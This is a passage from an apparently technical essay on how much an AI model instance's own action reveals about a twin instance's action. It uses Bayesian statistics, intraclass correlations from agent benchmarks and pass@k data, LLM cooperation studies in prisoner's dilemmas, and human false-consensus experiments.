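Only two patterns on such a list, "always A" and "always B", are compatible with exchangeability, since they correspond to θ = 1 and θ = 0. But a log of runs could also alternate between A and B, for example if the operator sends requests in turn to two servers that run different versions of the model.

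There is a weaker rule that holds for every prior. Write μₙ and vₙ for the mean and variance of the instance's distribution over θ once it has read n outputs. Before it reads them, it can work out that

$$v = E[v_n] + \mathrm{Var}(\mu_n).$$

By the law of total variance, the instance's current variance for θ equals the variance it expects to have after reading the record, plus the variance of its updated mean across the records it might read. The second term can't be negative, so the expected variance never rises with more data.

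In the fair-coin example, about 92% of five-output records contain both answers. These records rule out θ = 0 and θ = 1, which reduces v to zero. The other 8% or so contain only one answer and raise v to 0.046. The average v is 0.0038, below the instance's starting value of 0.005.

A particular record can still raise the variance, even with a Beta prior. Under the earlier Beta(0.1, 1.9) prior for a model that seldom refuses, one recorded refusal raises v from 0.016 to 0.058, because the instance is now much less sure that refusals are rare. But ρ falls from 1/3 to 1/4. An instance can therefore be less certain about θ than before and still learn less about its twin from its own action.

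### What spoils a record

All of this assumes that the outputs in the record are separate draws from the instance's own θ. This assumption fails if they came from another version of the model, or if the operator has since changed the temperature or the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message). A thousand outputs from last year's version may be weak evidence about this year's.

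Gupta and colleagues also warn that companies may cache responses, so that repeated requests don't produce fresh samples. Five identical answers from a cache are only one observation, and an instance that suspects that its model always gives the same answer would be badly misled if it counted them as five.

When one run writes ten answers in succession, each answer could influence the next, so the list isn't a record of ten separate instances. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) notes that de Finetti's theorem applies to such a sequence only if the model's probabilities for it are exchangeable. Present models don't meet that condition exactly. According to *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), changing the order of a set of examples can change a model's next-token probabilities even when the order carries no information. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language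 Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes a related failure, in which a model shifts its own average prediction by generating data and adding it to its context.

If the operator pastes a record of earlier outputs into the prompt, the instance reads text that the recorded runs never saw, so its θ may differ from theirs. A twin that reads the same record has the same θ as the instance, but the recorded outputs are evidence from a different prompt. For example, an instance that tends to copy the majority answer could have a much higher θ than the runs in the record.

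### Counting an entry as a fraction

An imperfect record is usually still worth something. Statisticians have a standard way to use one, called the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000 for combining old studies with new ones. It raises the probability of the old data to a power w between 0 and 1. With a Beta prior, this just multiplies the old counts by w, so the instance's distribution over θ becomes Beta(a + wk, b + w(n − k)) and

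$$\rho = \frac{1}{a+b+wn+1}.$$

*hdbayes* (2025), a software package for this kind of analysis, lets the user give each old data set its own fractional weight. An instance can do the same. Suppose it starts with the uniform prior and has 20 outputs from an earlier version, 16 of which are A, and 4 from the current version, one of which is A. If it counts each old output as a quarter of an observation, it has 9 observations, 5 of them A. Its credence that the twin answers A is then 6/11, or 0.55, and ρ is 1/12. If the old outputs counted in full, these values would be 0.69 and 1/27. The instance's own action always counts in full because it certainly comes from the right model and prompt, so in this example it weighs as much as four old outputs.

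The hard part is choosing the fraction. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives the one that gives the best predictions on average. For two possible actions, it is approximately

$$w = \frac{1}{2nD+1}, \qquad D = \theta_0\ln\frac{\theta_0}{\theta} + (1-\theta_0)\ln\frac{1-\theta_0}{1-\theta},$$

where θ₀ is the action probability behind the old outputs and θ is the current one. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two are equal and grows as they move apart. The record is then worth wn observations, and this can never exceed 1/(2D), however many old outputs there are.

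The next table shows the formula's results for 1,000 old outputs when the current θ is 0.5. The last column assumes the Jeffreys prior, which Reznik also uses for his exact calculations.

| θ behind the old outputs | Observations the record is worth | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.45 | 91 | 0.01 |
| 0.40 | 24 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 6 | 0.12 |

A long record from a somewhat different model can leave ρ far higher than the record's length suggests. With θ₀ at 0.3, even a million old outputs would count as only about six observations.

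An instance can't apply the formula directly, because it would need to know the θ it is trying to estimate. It could instead use a guess about how much θ usually changes between versions. Reznik points out that a rough guess is good enough for prediction, since doubling the best fraction makes the predictions only slightly worse. A rough guess is less adequate for ρ, because doubling the fraction in the bottom row would lower ρ from about 1/8 to about 1/14.

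Another option is to treat the fraction as unknown and learn it by comparing old outputs with current ones. Pawel, Aust and Held (2022) show in *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* that, with yes/no data and a Beta prior on the fraction, this method can discard the old data entirely but never gives it full weight, even when the old and current data agree perfectly. An instance whose only current output is its own answer also has almost nothing to compare with the old outputs.

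Counting each output as a fraction of an observation is also a poor way to handle selection. Suppose the operator ran the prompt 100 times and shows the instance five outputs, all A. If these are the first five, an instance with the uniform prior should have a credence of 6/7 that its twin answers A, and a ρ of 1/8. But if the operator went through all 100 and picked out five As, the instance has learned only that at least five outputs were A, which is likely unless θ is very small. Its credence should then be about 0.52 and its ρ about 0.30, almost as if it had seen no record. It could get the same credence by counting each output as about a fiftieth of an observation, but it could only find that fraction by first working out the effect of the selection.

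## How much the behaviour of real models varies from prompt to prompt

An instance with no record for its own prompt may still know how its model behaves on other prompts. Suppose developers have measured how often the model cooperates in a hundred differently worded dilemmas. If the instance has no reason to think its own prompt is unusual, it can treat that prompt as a random pick from the hundred. Its prior over θ is then the distribution of the hundred measured rates.

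### The intraclass correlation

Suppose a prisoner's dilemma is told as five different stories, for which θ, the probability of cooperating, is exactly 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. An instance that gets one of these prompts but doesn't know its θ has a prior mean of 0.6. The variance v is 0.04, so ρ is 0.04/(0.6 × 0.4), or 1/6. The instance's credence that its twin cooperates rises to 0.67 if the instance itself cooperates and falls to 0.50 if it defects.

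A statistician with no interest in twins would calculate the same number. She would run each prompt many times and find that the variance of all the outcomes together is 0.24, of which 0.04 lies between the prompts and 0.20 between repeated runs of one prompt. Statisticians call the share that lies between prompts the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}} = \frac{v}{\mu(1-\mu)} = \rho.$$

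Any experiment that runs each prompt in a set several times and scores each outcome as yes or no also measures ρ for an instance that knows only that its prompt belongs to the set.

### Rates estimated from a few runs

In practice nobody knows the rates exactly. Suppose each of the five rates was estimated from ten runs, and the model cooperated 9, 7, 6, 5 and 3 times. Some of that spread is due to chance. Even if θ were 0.6 for all five stories, counts at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time.

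The usual correction subtracts the spread that luck adds. *Business Arena* (2026), a test in which models trade in a simulated marketplace, gives it in the form

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{between}} = \frac{MS_{\text{between}} - MS_{\text{within}}}{R},$$

where R is the number of runs per group and the two mean squares come from a standard analysis of variance. For the five stories this takes three steps:

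- The variance of the observed rates is 0.05. (The sum of squares is divided by 4 and not 5, because the five stories are now a sample from a larger class.)
- The variance between runs of one story is 0.20 × 10/9, or 0.222. With ten runs per story, luck therefore adds 0.022 to the variance of the rates.
- This leaves 0.028 for real differences between stories, and an ICC of 0.028/(0.028 + 0.222) = 0.11.

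Without the correction, the ICC would have been 0.18. If the same five rates had come from a hundred runs each, the corrected ICC would be 0.19, because chance would explain much less of the spread in the rates.

A published ICC is useful here only if its groups are prompts. *Business Arena* reports 0.626 from ten runs per model, but its groups are models. That figure measures how much final net worth depends on which model is trading, which is of no use to an instance that knows which model it is.

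### Repeated runs of agent benchmarks

The best measurements come from tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools over several steps. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, asked models the same questions 64 times each. The questions came from GAIA, which tests reasoning and tool use at three levels of difficulty, and FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. The researchers ran the tests in October 2025 and do not state the sampling temperature.

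In the table below, A is a correct answer. The last three columns are calculated from the accuracy and between-question variance that Mustahsan and colleagues published. The values of ρ are within about 0.02 of their ICCs.

| Questions | Model, with web search | Accuracy | Twin correct, after own correct answer | Twin correct, after own wrong answer | ρ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 (53) | GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
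| GAIA Level 1 (53) | GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| GAIA Level 3 (26) | GPT-4o | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| GAIA Level 3 (26) | GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.65 |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| FRAMES (50) | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.50 |

Most of these values are above 1/2, the figure for the Jeffreys prior. On a sample of 50 GAIA questions, seven models had ICCs between 0.67 and 0.77, though their accuracy ranged from 13% to 59%. An instance that knew only that its question came from GAIA should therefore treat its own success or failure as strong evidence about its twin's.

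A better model does not always have a higher ρ. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o on both tests, but its ρ was higher on GAIA and lower on FRAMES. These models are well behind the current ones, so the numbers indicate the size of ρ on such tests but don't measure it for any model in use today.

With a Beta prior, seeing one earlier output on the same question lowers ρ to ρ/(1 + ρ). For GPT-5 on the easiest GAIA questions, ρ would drop from 0.79 to 0.44.

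The study also shows that too few runs can inflate the ICC. On GAIA Level 1, GPT-4o's ICC was 0.648 with two runs per question and fell steadily to 0.561 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues attribute the fall to overestimates of the between-question variance when there are few runs, and their formula uses the variance of the question averages without subtracting the noise. Subtracting it as in the five-story example lowers the two-run figure to 0.57, so most of the excess was noise.

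Some of the measured variation comes from the test setup rather than from sampling the model. The agents searched the live web, another model (o4-mini) graded the answers, and a run that took longer than 120 seconds counted as wrong. Random search failures would make ρ look too low. Timeouts could make it look too high if the same slow questions timed out in every run.

### Repeated attempts at maths and coding problems

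Another line of research asks how many problems a model solves if it gets many attempts at each. The standard measure is pass@k, the expected share of problems that the model solves at least once in k independent attempts. The first two values are enough to calculate ρ. A second attempt helps only when the first one fails and the second succeeds, which has probability θ(1 − θ) for a given problem. The gain from pass@1 to pass@2 is therefore the average of θ(1 − θ), the variance within problems, and

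$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{pass@2} - \text{pass@1}}{\text{pass@1}\,(1-\text{pass@1})}.$$

If a model solves 40% of problems in one attempt and 50% within two, ρ is 1 − 0.10/0.24, or about 0.58. If it solved 64% within two, ρ would be 0, because independent attempts with the same θ on every problem would give that rate.

Researchers often assume that success rates follow a Beta distribution across problems. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) does so, for instance. Such a fit gives ρ directly as 1/(α + β + 1), where α and β are the parameters called a and b in the earlier sections. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit the distribution to the raw counts. If the model succeeds s times in b attempts at a problem, the probability of that count is

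$$\binom{b}{s}\frac{\mathrm{B}(s+\alpha,\; b-s+\beta)}{\mathrm{B}(\alpha,\beta)},$$

where B is the beta function. They multiply these probabilities over all the problems and choose the α and β that make the product largest. This beta-binomial method allows for luck automatically, because a count from few attempts is compatible with a wide range of rates. It also copes with problems that the model never solved, whose measured rate of exactly 0 causes trouble for methods that fit the rates themselves.

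For the five stories, the method gives roughly Beta(7.5, 5) and a ρ of 0.07, about a third lower than the 0.11 from the analysis of variance. The two methods allow for the small number of stories in different ways, and with only five stories this has a large effect on the estimate.

Kazdan and colleagues used datasets with 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems, including competition maths from the MATH benchmark and programming tasks from Code Contests. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) looked at how the success rates of Pythia, a family of small open models, were distributed over 128 MATH problems. The rates clustered near zero, and the researchers report that most of the distributions they studied had a maximum success rate well below 1, such as 0.01 or 0.1.

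A low maximum puts a ceiling on ρ. If no θ is above m, then θ² is never more than mθ, and the argument that kept ρ at or below 1 gives a tighter limit:

$$\rho \le \frac{m-\mu}{1-\mu} < m.$$

If the success rate is at most 0.1 on every question, ρ is below 0.1 however unevenly the rates are spread. The agents had a much higher ρ because they nearly always got some questions right and others wrong. A weak model on hard problems nearly always fails many of them and reliably solves none, so a success there is mostly luck and the twin would probably not repeat it.

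There is some disagreement over whether an ordinary Beta distribution is flexible enough. Schaeffer and colleagues found that they needed an extra parameter for the maximum rate, but Kazdan and colleagues found that the extra parameter did not improve their predictions of pass@k. However, we can learn little about ρ from a good prediction of pass@k for large k. As Kazdan and colleagues point out, success over very many attempts depends almost entirely on the hardest problems. ρ also depends heavily on θ for the easier ones. Suppose half the problems are impossible. The model solves about half the problems in a thousand attempts whether the other half have a θ of 0.25 or 0.75, but ρ is 0.14 in the first case and 0.60 in the second.

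### Cooperation in dilemmas

Much less evidence is available on choices in a prisoner's dilemma. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, asked each model 50 times for its first move in a repeated dilemma, with settings that make output nearly deterministic. The prompt called the options L and R and avoided the game's usual vocabulary. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 cooperated all 50 times, and Gemini 2.5 Pro cooperated 41 times.

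They then added single sentences to the prompt. Four of these were competitive, such as "Think about winning," and under each of them Claude and GPT-4o defected always or almost always. Across the neutral wording and these four, both models have a θ near 1 in the neutral wording and near 0 in the rest, so ρ is close to 1. Gemini's θ is 0.82 in the neutral wording and near 0 in the rest, so its ρ is about 0.78.

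Those figures are correct for an instance that doesn't know which of the five wordings it has, but every instance can read its own prompt. An instance told to exploit the other player already expects both itself and its twin to defect. The rates also come from a repeated game, where cooperating early can lead to better results later, so they don't apply to a single round.

In single-round games, recent models seem to behave in the opposite way. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four one-shot dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, and all six defected throughout. Every measured cooperation rate was 0, so the formula for ρ gives 0/0 and ρ is undefined. An instance of such a model learns nothing about its twin from defecting, because it already expected the twin to defect. It is unclear how much it would learn from cooperating because, as with the rare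 refusals discussed earlier, we can't tell from these rates whether cooperation would be a random slip or the usual response to an unusual prompt.

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) reports how often three open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, cooperated in a one-shot game with 121 payoff combinations, 25 of which are prisoner's dilemmas. The average cooperation rates were 0.40 for Llama, 0.57 for Qwen and 0.72 for Mistral. These averages don't determine ρ. For Llama, ρ would be 0 if it cooperated at a rate of 0.40 in every game, and 1 if it always cooperated in 40% of the games and never in the rest. The models fall somewhere in between. Mistral, for example, cooperated less in games where exploiting a cooperator has a higher payoff than mutual cooperation.

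Llama's cooperation also depended on how the researchers asked for the answer. When it had to reply with a single letter, its cooperation looked almost random across the grid. When it reasoned in steps first, and a second model removed replies that failed a logic check, clear regions of cooperation and defection appeared. This suggests that reasoning can raise the share of variation that lies between prompts. But part of the change may come from the filter, which removes runs based on their content, so the rates among the remaining runs are not the model's θ. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), a study of agent evaluation, warns that restricting the data to runs with a certain outcome can bias the variance estimate, so it reports its ICCs both with and without the restriction.

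The 32 dilemmas that researchers used to train Kimi K2.6 are all twin prisoner's dilemmas with different stories, so their cooperation rates could help show how much behaviour varies from prompt to prompt. However, the published appendix gives only the prompts, not the rates. The rates would also overstate the usual spread, because the researchers picked prompts on which the untrained model's cooperation rate varied. Suppose that out of 1,000 possible stories, 900 have a θ of 0.9, 50 have 0.5 and 50 have 0.1. For a story picked at random, ρ is 0.27. If someone takes equal numbers from the three groups to get more variety, ρ is 0.43 for the same model.

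The most useful data for an instance in a one-shot dilemma would show how often the model makes each choice under each of many neutral rewordings of the same game, with every version run many times at the temperature in use. None of these experiments was designed to produce such data.

### Which prompts count as similar

The ICC depends on which prompts are compared. Suppose a model cooperates at rates of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in three repeated dilemmas, and at rates of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in three one-shot dilemmas. Within each group, ρ is 0.07. Across all six, the mean is 0.5, v is 0.167 and ρ is 0.67, because the large gap between the groups counts as variation between prompts. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* avoids pooling its tasks because differences between the task averages would raise the pooled ICC above the value for every single task.

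Pooling can also inflate ρ only slightly. For GPT-4o on all 165 GAIA questions, ρ is 0.62, while the separate values for the three levels are 0.57, 0.67 and 0.31. The average of the separate values, weighted by μ(1 − μ) and the number of questions, is 0.61, and pooling can never bring ρ below this average. An instance that learned its question's level would gain very little, because the questions within a level differ so much.

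Recognising that its prompt belongs to a narrow class, such as close paraphrases of that prompt, lowers an instance's ρ only if the instance also has data about the class. If the model behaves almost identically across the class, the ICC is near 0, but the ICC measures the spread around the class average and equals the instance's ρ only if the instance knows that average. For example, if an instance in one of the one-shot dilemmas above knows that the model cooperates about 10% of the time in such games, its ρ is 0.07. If it knows only that one kind of dilemma has cooperation rates around 0.9 and the other around 0.1, and has no idea which is which, its ρ is 0.67, even though it can see that its own game is one-shot.

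The instance should use the narrowest class for which it knows some rates, and add its remaining uncertainty about the class average to v. But a narrow class usually contains few measured prompts. Running three paraphrases ten times each gives a good estimate of the average rate but a very poor estimate of how much the rate varies from prompt to prompt. A whole benchmark gives a precise ICC, but for a class that the instance can often tell is too broad.

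Applying an ICC measured on problem-solving to a dilemma is harder to justify. Problems range from trivial to impossible for a given model, so its success rates tend to be near 0 or 1. We have no similar reason to expect cooperation rates to cluster there across neutral rewordings of one dilemma. Those rates may be close together at almost any level, or change sharply when a word makes the dilemma resemble a familiar puzzle. Test designers also favour questions that separate strong models from weak ones, whereas the dilemmas an instance meets in ordinary work aren't selected this way.

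The outcomes also differ, because two wrong answers count as a match in these ICCs even if one agent says 12 and the other 18, whereas two defections are the same action. For an instance in a dilemma, I expect measurements from a few dilemmas to be a better guide than a precise ICC of 0.7 from GAIA, even though they would give a much rougher estimate.

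## People who predict others from their own choice

A student who agrees to a request and then guesses how many other students would agree is in much the same position as an instance that has answered A and has to predict its twin. People's guesses in this position lean towards their own choice, and psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether that is a mistake.

In *The "False Consensus Effect"*, Ross, Greene and House (1977) asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Forty-eight agreed. Every student then estimated what percentage of others would agree. Those who had agreed estimated 62% on average, and those who had refused estimated 33%. Another 104 students only imagined the request, and the corresponding averages were 61% and 30%. In a separate questionnaire, 80 students classified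 themselves on 34 points, such as whether they were shy or preferred brown bread to white. On 32 of the 34, students who put themselves in a category thought it more common than the other students did.

Ross and colleagues called this the false consensus effect. They claimed only that people who make a choice think it is more common than people who choose otherwise do. A tightrope walker knows that few people would join him, but he should still give a higher estimate than people who stay on the ground. Ross and colleagues suggested several causes. People mostly know others like themselves, and their own choice comes to mind more easily than the alternative. People also imagine the details of a situation differently, so a student who pictures her classmates jeering will refuse to wear the sign and expect others to refuse too.

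### A sample of one

Those who called the effect false argued that two groups with different averages can't both be right. The psychologist Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that both groups could be reasoning correctly, because they have different evidence. Dawes (1999), in *A message from psychologists to economists*, explains this with a bag of red and blue chips. One person draws a blue chip, another draws a red one, and each estimates the share of blue chips in the bag. If they gave the same estimate, a single draw would count for nothing. The same would then be true of each later draw, so even a hundred thousand draws would teach them nothing.

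A person's own choice is also a draw from the population. With a uniform prior, someone who makes a choice should therefore estimate that two thirds of others would make it, and someone who doesn't should estimate one third, as for an instance with no record. These estimates differ by 33 percentage points. The estimates from students who faced the real sandwich board differed by 29 points.

Some of Dawes's critics objected that, from her own point of view, a person isn't a random draw. Dawes asked why her choice should be any more or less informative about Stanford students than that of the previous student to take part.

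He also gave an example with three people and two yes/no questions. One person says yes to the first question and two say yes to the second. If one of them knows that the two rates are 1/3 and 2/3, but not which question has which, her best estimate of the rate is 5/9 for a question she said yes to and 4/9 for one she said no to. These estimates differ by 1/9, which equals ρ, since μ is 1/2 and v is 1/36. Her mean squared error is 2/81, compared with 1/36 if she always guesses 1/2.

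Dawes's colleagues accepted this result but thought it depended on the group being small, so that each person's answer noticeably changes the group's rate. Dawes replied that the correlation doesn't depend on the group's size.

Dawes also cites evidence that projecting one's own answer helps. When students in Oregon predicted the majority answers of Berkeley students to a personality questionnaire, they were quite accurate when they predicted that the majority agreed with them, but had no accuracy when they predicted that it disagreed.

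His argument makes it difficult to show that anyone projects too much. Without other information, a gap of any size between 0 and 100 points is correct for some prior. A fair test has to show people other answers as well and measure how much weight they still give their own.

### Krueger and Clement's three experiments

Krueger and Clement (1994) ran that kind of test in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, after a first experiment that tried to remove the bias directly. In Experiment 1, 122 Brown University students agreed or disagreed with 40 statements from a personality inventory, such as "I like poetry", and later estimated what percentage of people would agree with each. Some students read a warning that people who agree with a statement usually guess too high and people who disagree usually guess too low. Some saw the true percentage after every estimate. Others got both the warning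 and the true percentages, or neither.

For all 40 statements, the students who agreed gave a higher average estimate than those who disagreed. The average gap was 12.7 points with no help, 12.0 with the warning, 10.9 with feedback and 9.1 with both. Krueger and Clement found no statistically significant effect of either kind of help.

A gap of that size isn't necessarily too large, so they also checked the estimates against the true rates. Their correlations imply that true agreement was about 6 points higher for the statements a typical student accepted than for those she rejected, while her estimates were about 14 points higher. Her own answers were informative, and without them the estimates would have had almost no correlation with the true rates, but she adjusted her estimates more than twice as much as she should have. Students whose answers were typical of the population projected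 no more than students whose answers were unusual.

In Experiment 2, 97 students each responded to the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and estimated how many people would agree with it. The computer then showed them one other participant's answer, described as a random draw from a database, and they estimated again. Both answers are samples of one, so they should count equally. But the student's own answer made a difference of 21 points to the final estimate, compared with under 10 for the other participant's.

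| Own answer | Other participant's answer | Average final estimate | Estimate with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | 71% | 75% |
| Agree | Disagree | 59% | 50% |
| Disagree | Agree | 47% | 50% |
| Disagree | Disagree | 40% | 25% |

In each of the middle two rows, one person agrees and one disagrees, so anyone with exchangeable beliefs should give the same estimate in both, whatever their prior. The students' averages were 12 points apart. But under a uniform prior, each of the two answers should have made a difference of 25 points, so the students didn't overweight their own answers. Their larger mistake was to give the other person's answer too little weight.

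In Experiment 3, 222 students read about the Stanford sandwich-board study and estimated how many people had agreed to wear the sign. They then imagined meeting one participant, then 3, then 20, all of whom had agreed, and gave a new estimate each time. They also said whether they would have agreed themselves. Another 97 students did the same task with an urn of 100 chips. They were told that every mixture of red and blue was equally likely. Every chip they imagined drawing was blue.

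Three quarters of the chip group still said 50% after the first blue chip, when the correct answer was 67%. After 20 blue chips, their average was 84%, and the correct answer was 95%. The sandwich-board group changed their estimates even less. Learning that the first participant had agreed made no significant difference. After learning that 20 had agreed, those who would have agreed themselves estimated 67%, and those who would have refused estimated 52%.

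With a uniform prior, the predictions of people who agree and people who refuse should differ by 1/(n + 3) after n other answers. Krueger and Clement use 1/22 instead of 1/23 for n = 20 because they count a person's own answer as one of the 20. The observed gap in this table for three other answers is calculated from the changes they report.

| Other answers seen, all "agreed" | Gap with a uniform prior | Observed gap |
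|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 points | 20 points |
| 3 | 17 points | 17 points |
| 20 | 4 points | 15 points |

By this standard, the students gave their own answers too little weight when they had no other information, and more than three times the correct weight after seeing 20 other answers. The correct weight falls quickly as more answers are seen, but the weight the students gave hardly changed. Krueger and Clement's statistical test didn't detect any narrowing of the gap.

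A different Beta prior doesn't fix this. With one that fits the initial gap of 20 points, the gap would still fall to 4 points after 20 answers. It would be 15 points only if each reported answer counted about a twelfth as much as the student's own. A prior that includes a small chance of complete unanimity can keep ρ high after 20 identical answers, as the fair-coin example showed, but it would also have pushed the estimates of students who agreed close to 100%.

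### Real choices and paid estimates

Krueger and Clement concluded that the bias was "ineradicable", but Engelmann and Strobel's *The False Consensus Effect Disappears* (2001) reported conditions in which it disappeared. Groups of 16 people made simple choices, such as whether to take their payment immediately or wait a month for 10% more. In half the rounds, each person saw the choices of four others, picked at random, before estimating the choices of the remaining 11. Accurate estimates earned money. Participants gave their own choice significantly less weight than another person's, the opposite of the error in Krueger and Clement's experiments.

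In *The False Consensus Effect*, Engelmann and Strobel (2004) then looked for conditions under which the error would reappear. They divided 128 people into groups of four, and each person decided whether to start a lottery in their group. A lottery took €2 from each member and gave €10 to one of them at random. Everyone then estimated how many of the 12 people in three other groups had started one, and an exact answer earned €15.

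Some participants saw how many people in their group had started a lottery. Others saw only their own payoff, but they could work out the number from it. For example, someone who began with €10, started a lottery and ended with €16 must have won one lottery and paid for two, so exactly one other member had started one. In both versions, all four members of a group had the same information about the same four choices. Those who had started a lottery and those who hadn't should therefore have given the same estimate on average.

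Among the groups that saw the number, nine had members who had made different choices. In seven of these, people who had started a lottery gave lower estimates than the others. They gave higher estimates in one group and equal estimates in another. Among people who saw only their payoff, ten groups had members who had made different choices, and those who had started a lottery gave higher estimates in all ten. The difference was more than 3 people out of 12 in six of these groups.

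The people who saw only their payoff also spent less time on their estimates, an average of 59 seconds compared with 77. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that most of them never thought of working out the others' choices. They attribute this to a failure to process information rather than a special attachment to one's own choice. Money alone didn't stop people from projecting. In a third version, participants made paid guesses about their own group before they had any information, and 21 of the 23 who had started a lottery expected at least two of the other three to have done the same.

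But this explanation doesn't fully account for Krueger and Clement's results, because their students also saw the other answers plainly and still gave them too little weight. Those students had no money at stake, though, and in the third experiment they imagined both the request and the people they met. Engelmann and Strobel's participants made real choices and saw real answers, so their results are better evidence of how people treat a sample they have reason to trust.

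The wording of the question also affects the result. In *False Consensus About False Consensus*, Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2013) asked 104 people about ten characteristics, such as smoking or believing in God. Some participants estimated how many people had a characteristic, some how many lacked it, and some both. For several characteristics, the gap changed direction depending on the question. One reason may be that people count the members of a group from memory and forget some. Suppose half of someone's acquaintances smoke and he remembers 80% of whichever group he is counting. He will say 40% whether he is asked about smokers or non-smokers, but 40% non-smokers implies 60% smokers.

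People's estimates for the whole country also correlated at 0.89 with their estimates for their own acquaintances. They may therefore seem to put too much weight on themselves partly because they trust a biased sample of friends too much. Such errors can still cancel out when many people's estimates are averaged. In a shopping study on the blog Data Colada, people assumed that others had bought the same things as they had, but the average estimates correlated at 0.95 with actual purchases.

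### When one's own answer should count for more

People know why they made their own choice and usually know nothing about a stranger's reasons. Krueger and Clement suggest that this is partly why people don't see themselves as just another member of the sample. If most others would share a person's reason, it can justify giving that person's own choice more weight than a stranger's in that particular case. The same applies to an instance's chain of reasoning.

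But reasons can't justify a larger average gap. Suppose the average estimate among people who agree should be 67%. If half of them correctly go up to 80% because their reasons were common, the other half must have had less common reasons and should go down to about 53%, which keeps the average at 67%. The same holds for people who disagree, so private reasons can't explain the 12-point difference in Experiment 2 unless people misjudge how common their reasons are. This limit also applies to an instance that has read its own chain of reasoning.

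Doubt about the other answers is a better justification, because anyone who sees those answers can have it. In Experiment 3, the researchers invented the 20 participants who all agreed. If 60% of students agree, as they did at Stanford, the chance that 20 students picked at random would all agree is about 1 in 27,000. A student who suspected that the answers were selected or made up would have been right to discount them. But people in the chip group were told to imagine random draws and also moved too little, so suspicion probably doesn't explain everything.

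People's own answers can mislead them about how others will answer. Dawes describes a study in which MBA students tried to predict how ordinary consumers had answered a survey. The students' own answers tended to be the opposite of the consumers', so projecting them made the predictions worse. An instance doesn't have this problem with a twin on the same prompt, because both have the same probability θ.

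### The same test on language models

*People will agree what I think* (2024) examines whether language models show a false consensus effect. A model that expects others to share its answer isn't necessarily making a mistake, for the reason Dawes gave. Experiment 2 suggests a stricter test. Researchers could run one prompt many times, show a B from another run to every instance that answered A, and show an A to every instance that answered B. Each instance would then know of one A and one B, and would estimate the chance that a third run answers A. The two groups' average estimates should be equal under any prior, so a higher average among the instances that answered A would mean that they were giving their own answers too much weight.

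This test is easier to control with models than with people. Krueger and Clement point out that most studies of the effect are correlational, because researchers don't assign people their opinions at random. With a model, researchers can run the same prompt until both answers turn up. They could instead write an A into the transcript as if the instance had chosen it, but an A that somebody else wrote is no evidence about θ, and an instance that recognised this would be right to ignore it.

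The order of the answers would also have to vary, because the small models that Gupta and colleagues tested gave the most weight to the latest coin flips. An instance could therefore seem to give its own answer too much weight just because that answer came last.

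## Twins with different prompts, a shared random seed or linked sampling

Every calculation so far has assumed that the twins share one θ and that the software makes a separate random draw for each. Either assumption can fail, because deployed copies of a model usually read different text, and an operator can start them from the same seed or use a sampling method that pushes their answers apart. An instance's action can still be evidence about its twin's, but the formula v/(μ(1 − μ)) no longer covers every case, and ρ may not be zero even when θ is known.

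### Different prompts

Suppose the instance does A with probability θ₁ and its twin, which reads another prompt, does A with probability θ₂. The instance's prior now covers the two numbers jointly, with means μ₁ and μ₂. For given values, the chance that both do A is θ₁θ₂, because the draws are still separate. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so this chance comes to μ₁μ₂ + cov(θ₁, θ₂). Dividing by μ₁, and doing the same for a B, gives

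$$P(\text{twin does A} \mid \text{I do A}) = \mu_2 + \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2)}{\mu_1}, \qquad P(\text{twin does A} \mid \text{I do not}) = \mu_2 - \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2)}{1-\mu_1}.$$

The difference between them is

$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(\theta_1,\theta_2)}{\mu_1(1-\mu_1)}.$$

If both prompts have the same θ, the covariance is just v and this is the old formula.

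An instance might have a uniform prior for each prompt and a correlation of 0.5 between θ₁ and θ₂, for example because it thinks there is an even chance that the difference between the prompts is irrelevant, so that θ₂ = θ₁, and that otherwise the two are independent. Each θ has a variance of 1/12, so their covariance is 1/24. Each action has a variance of 1/4, so the correlation between the actions, ρ, is (1/24)/(1/4) = 1/6. The instance's credence that its twin does A is then 7/12 after doing A itself and 5/12 after doing B. If the prompts were the same, ρ would be 1/3.

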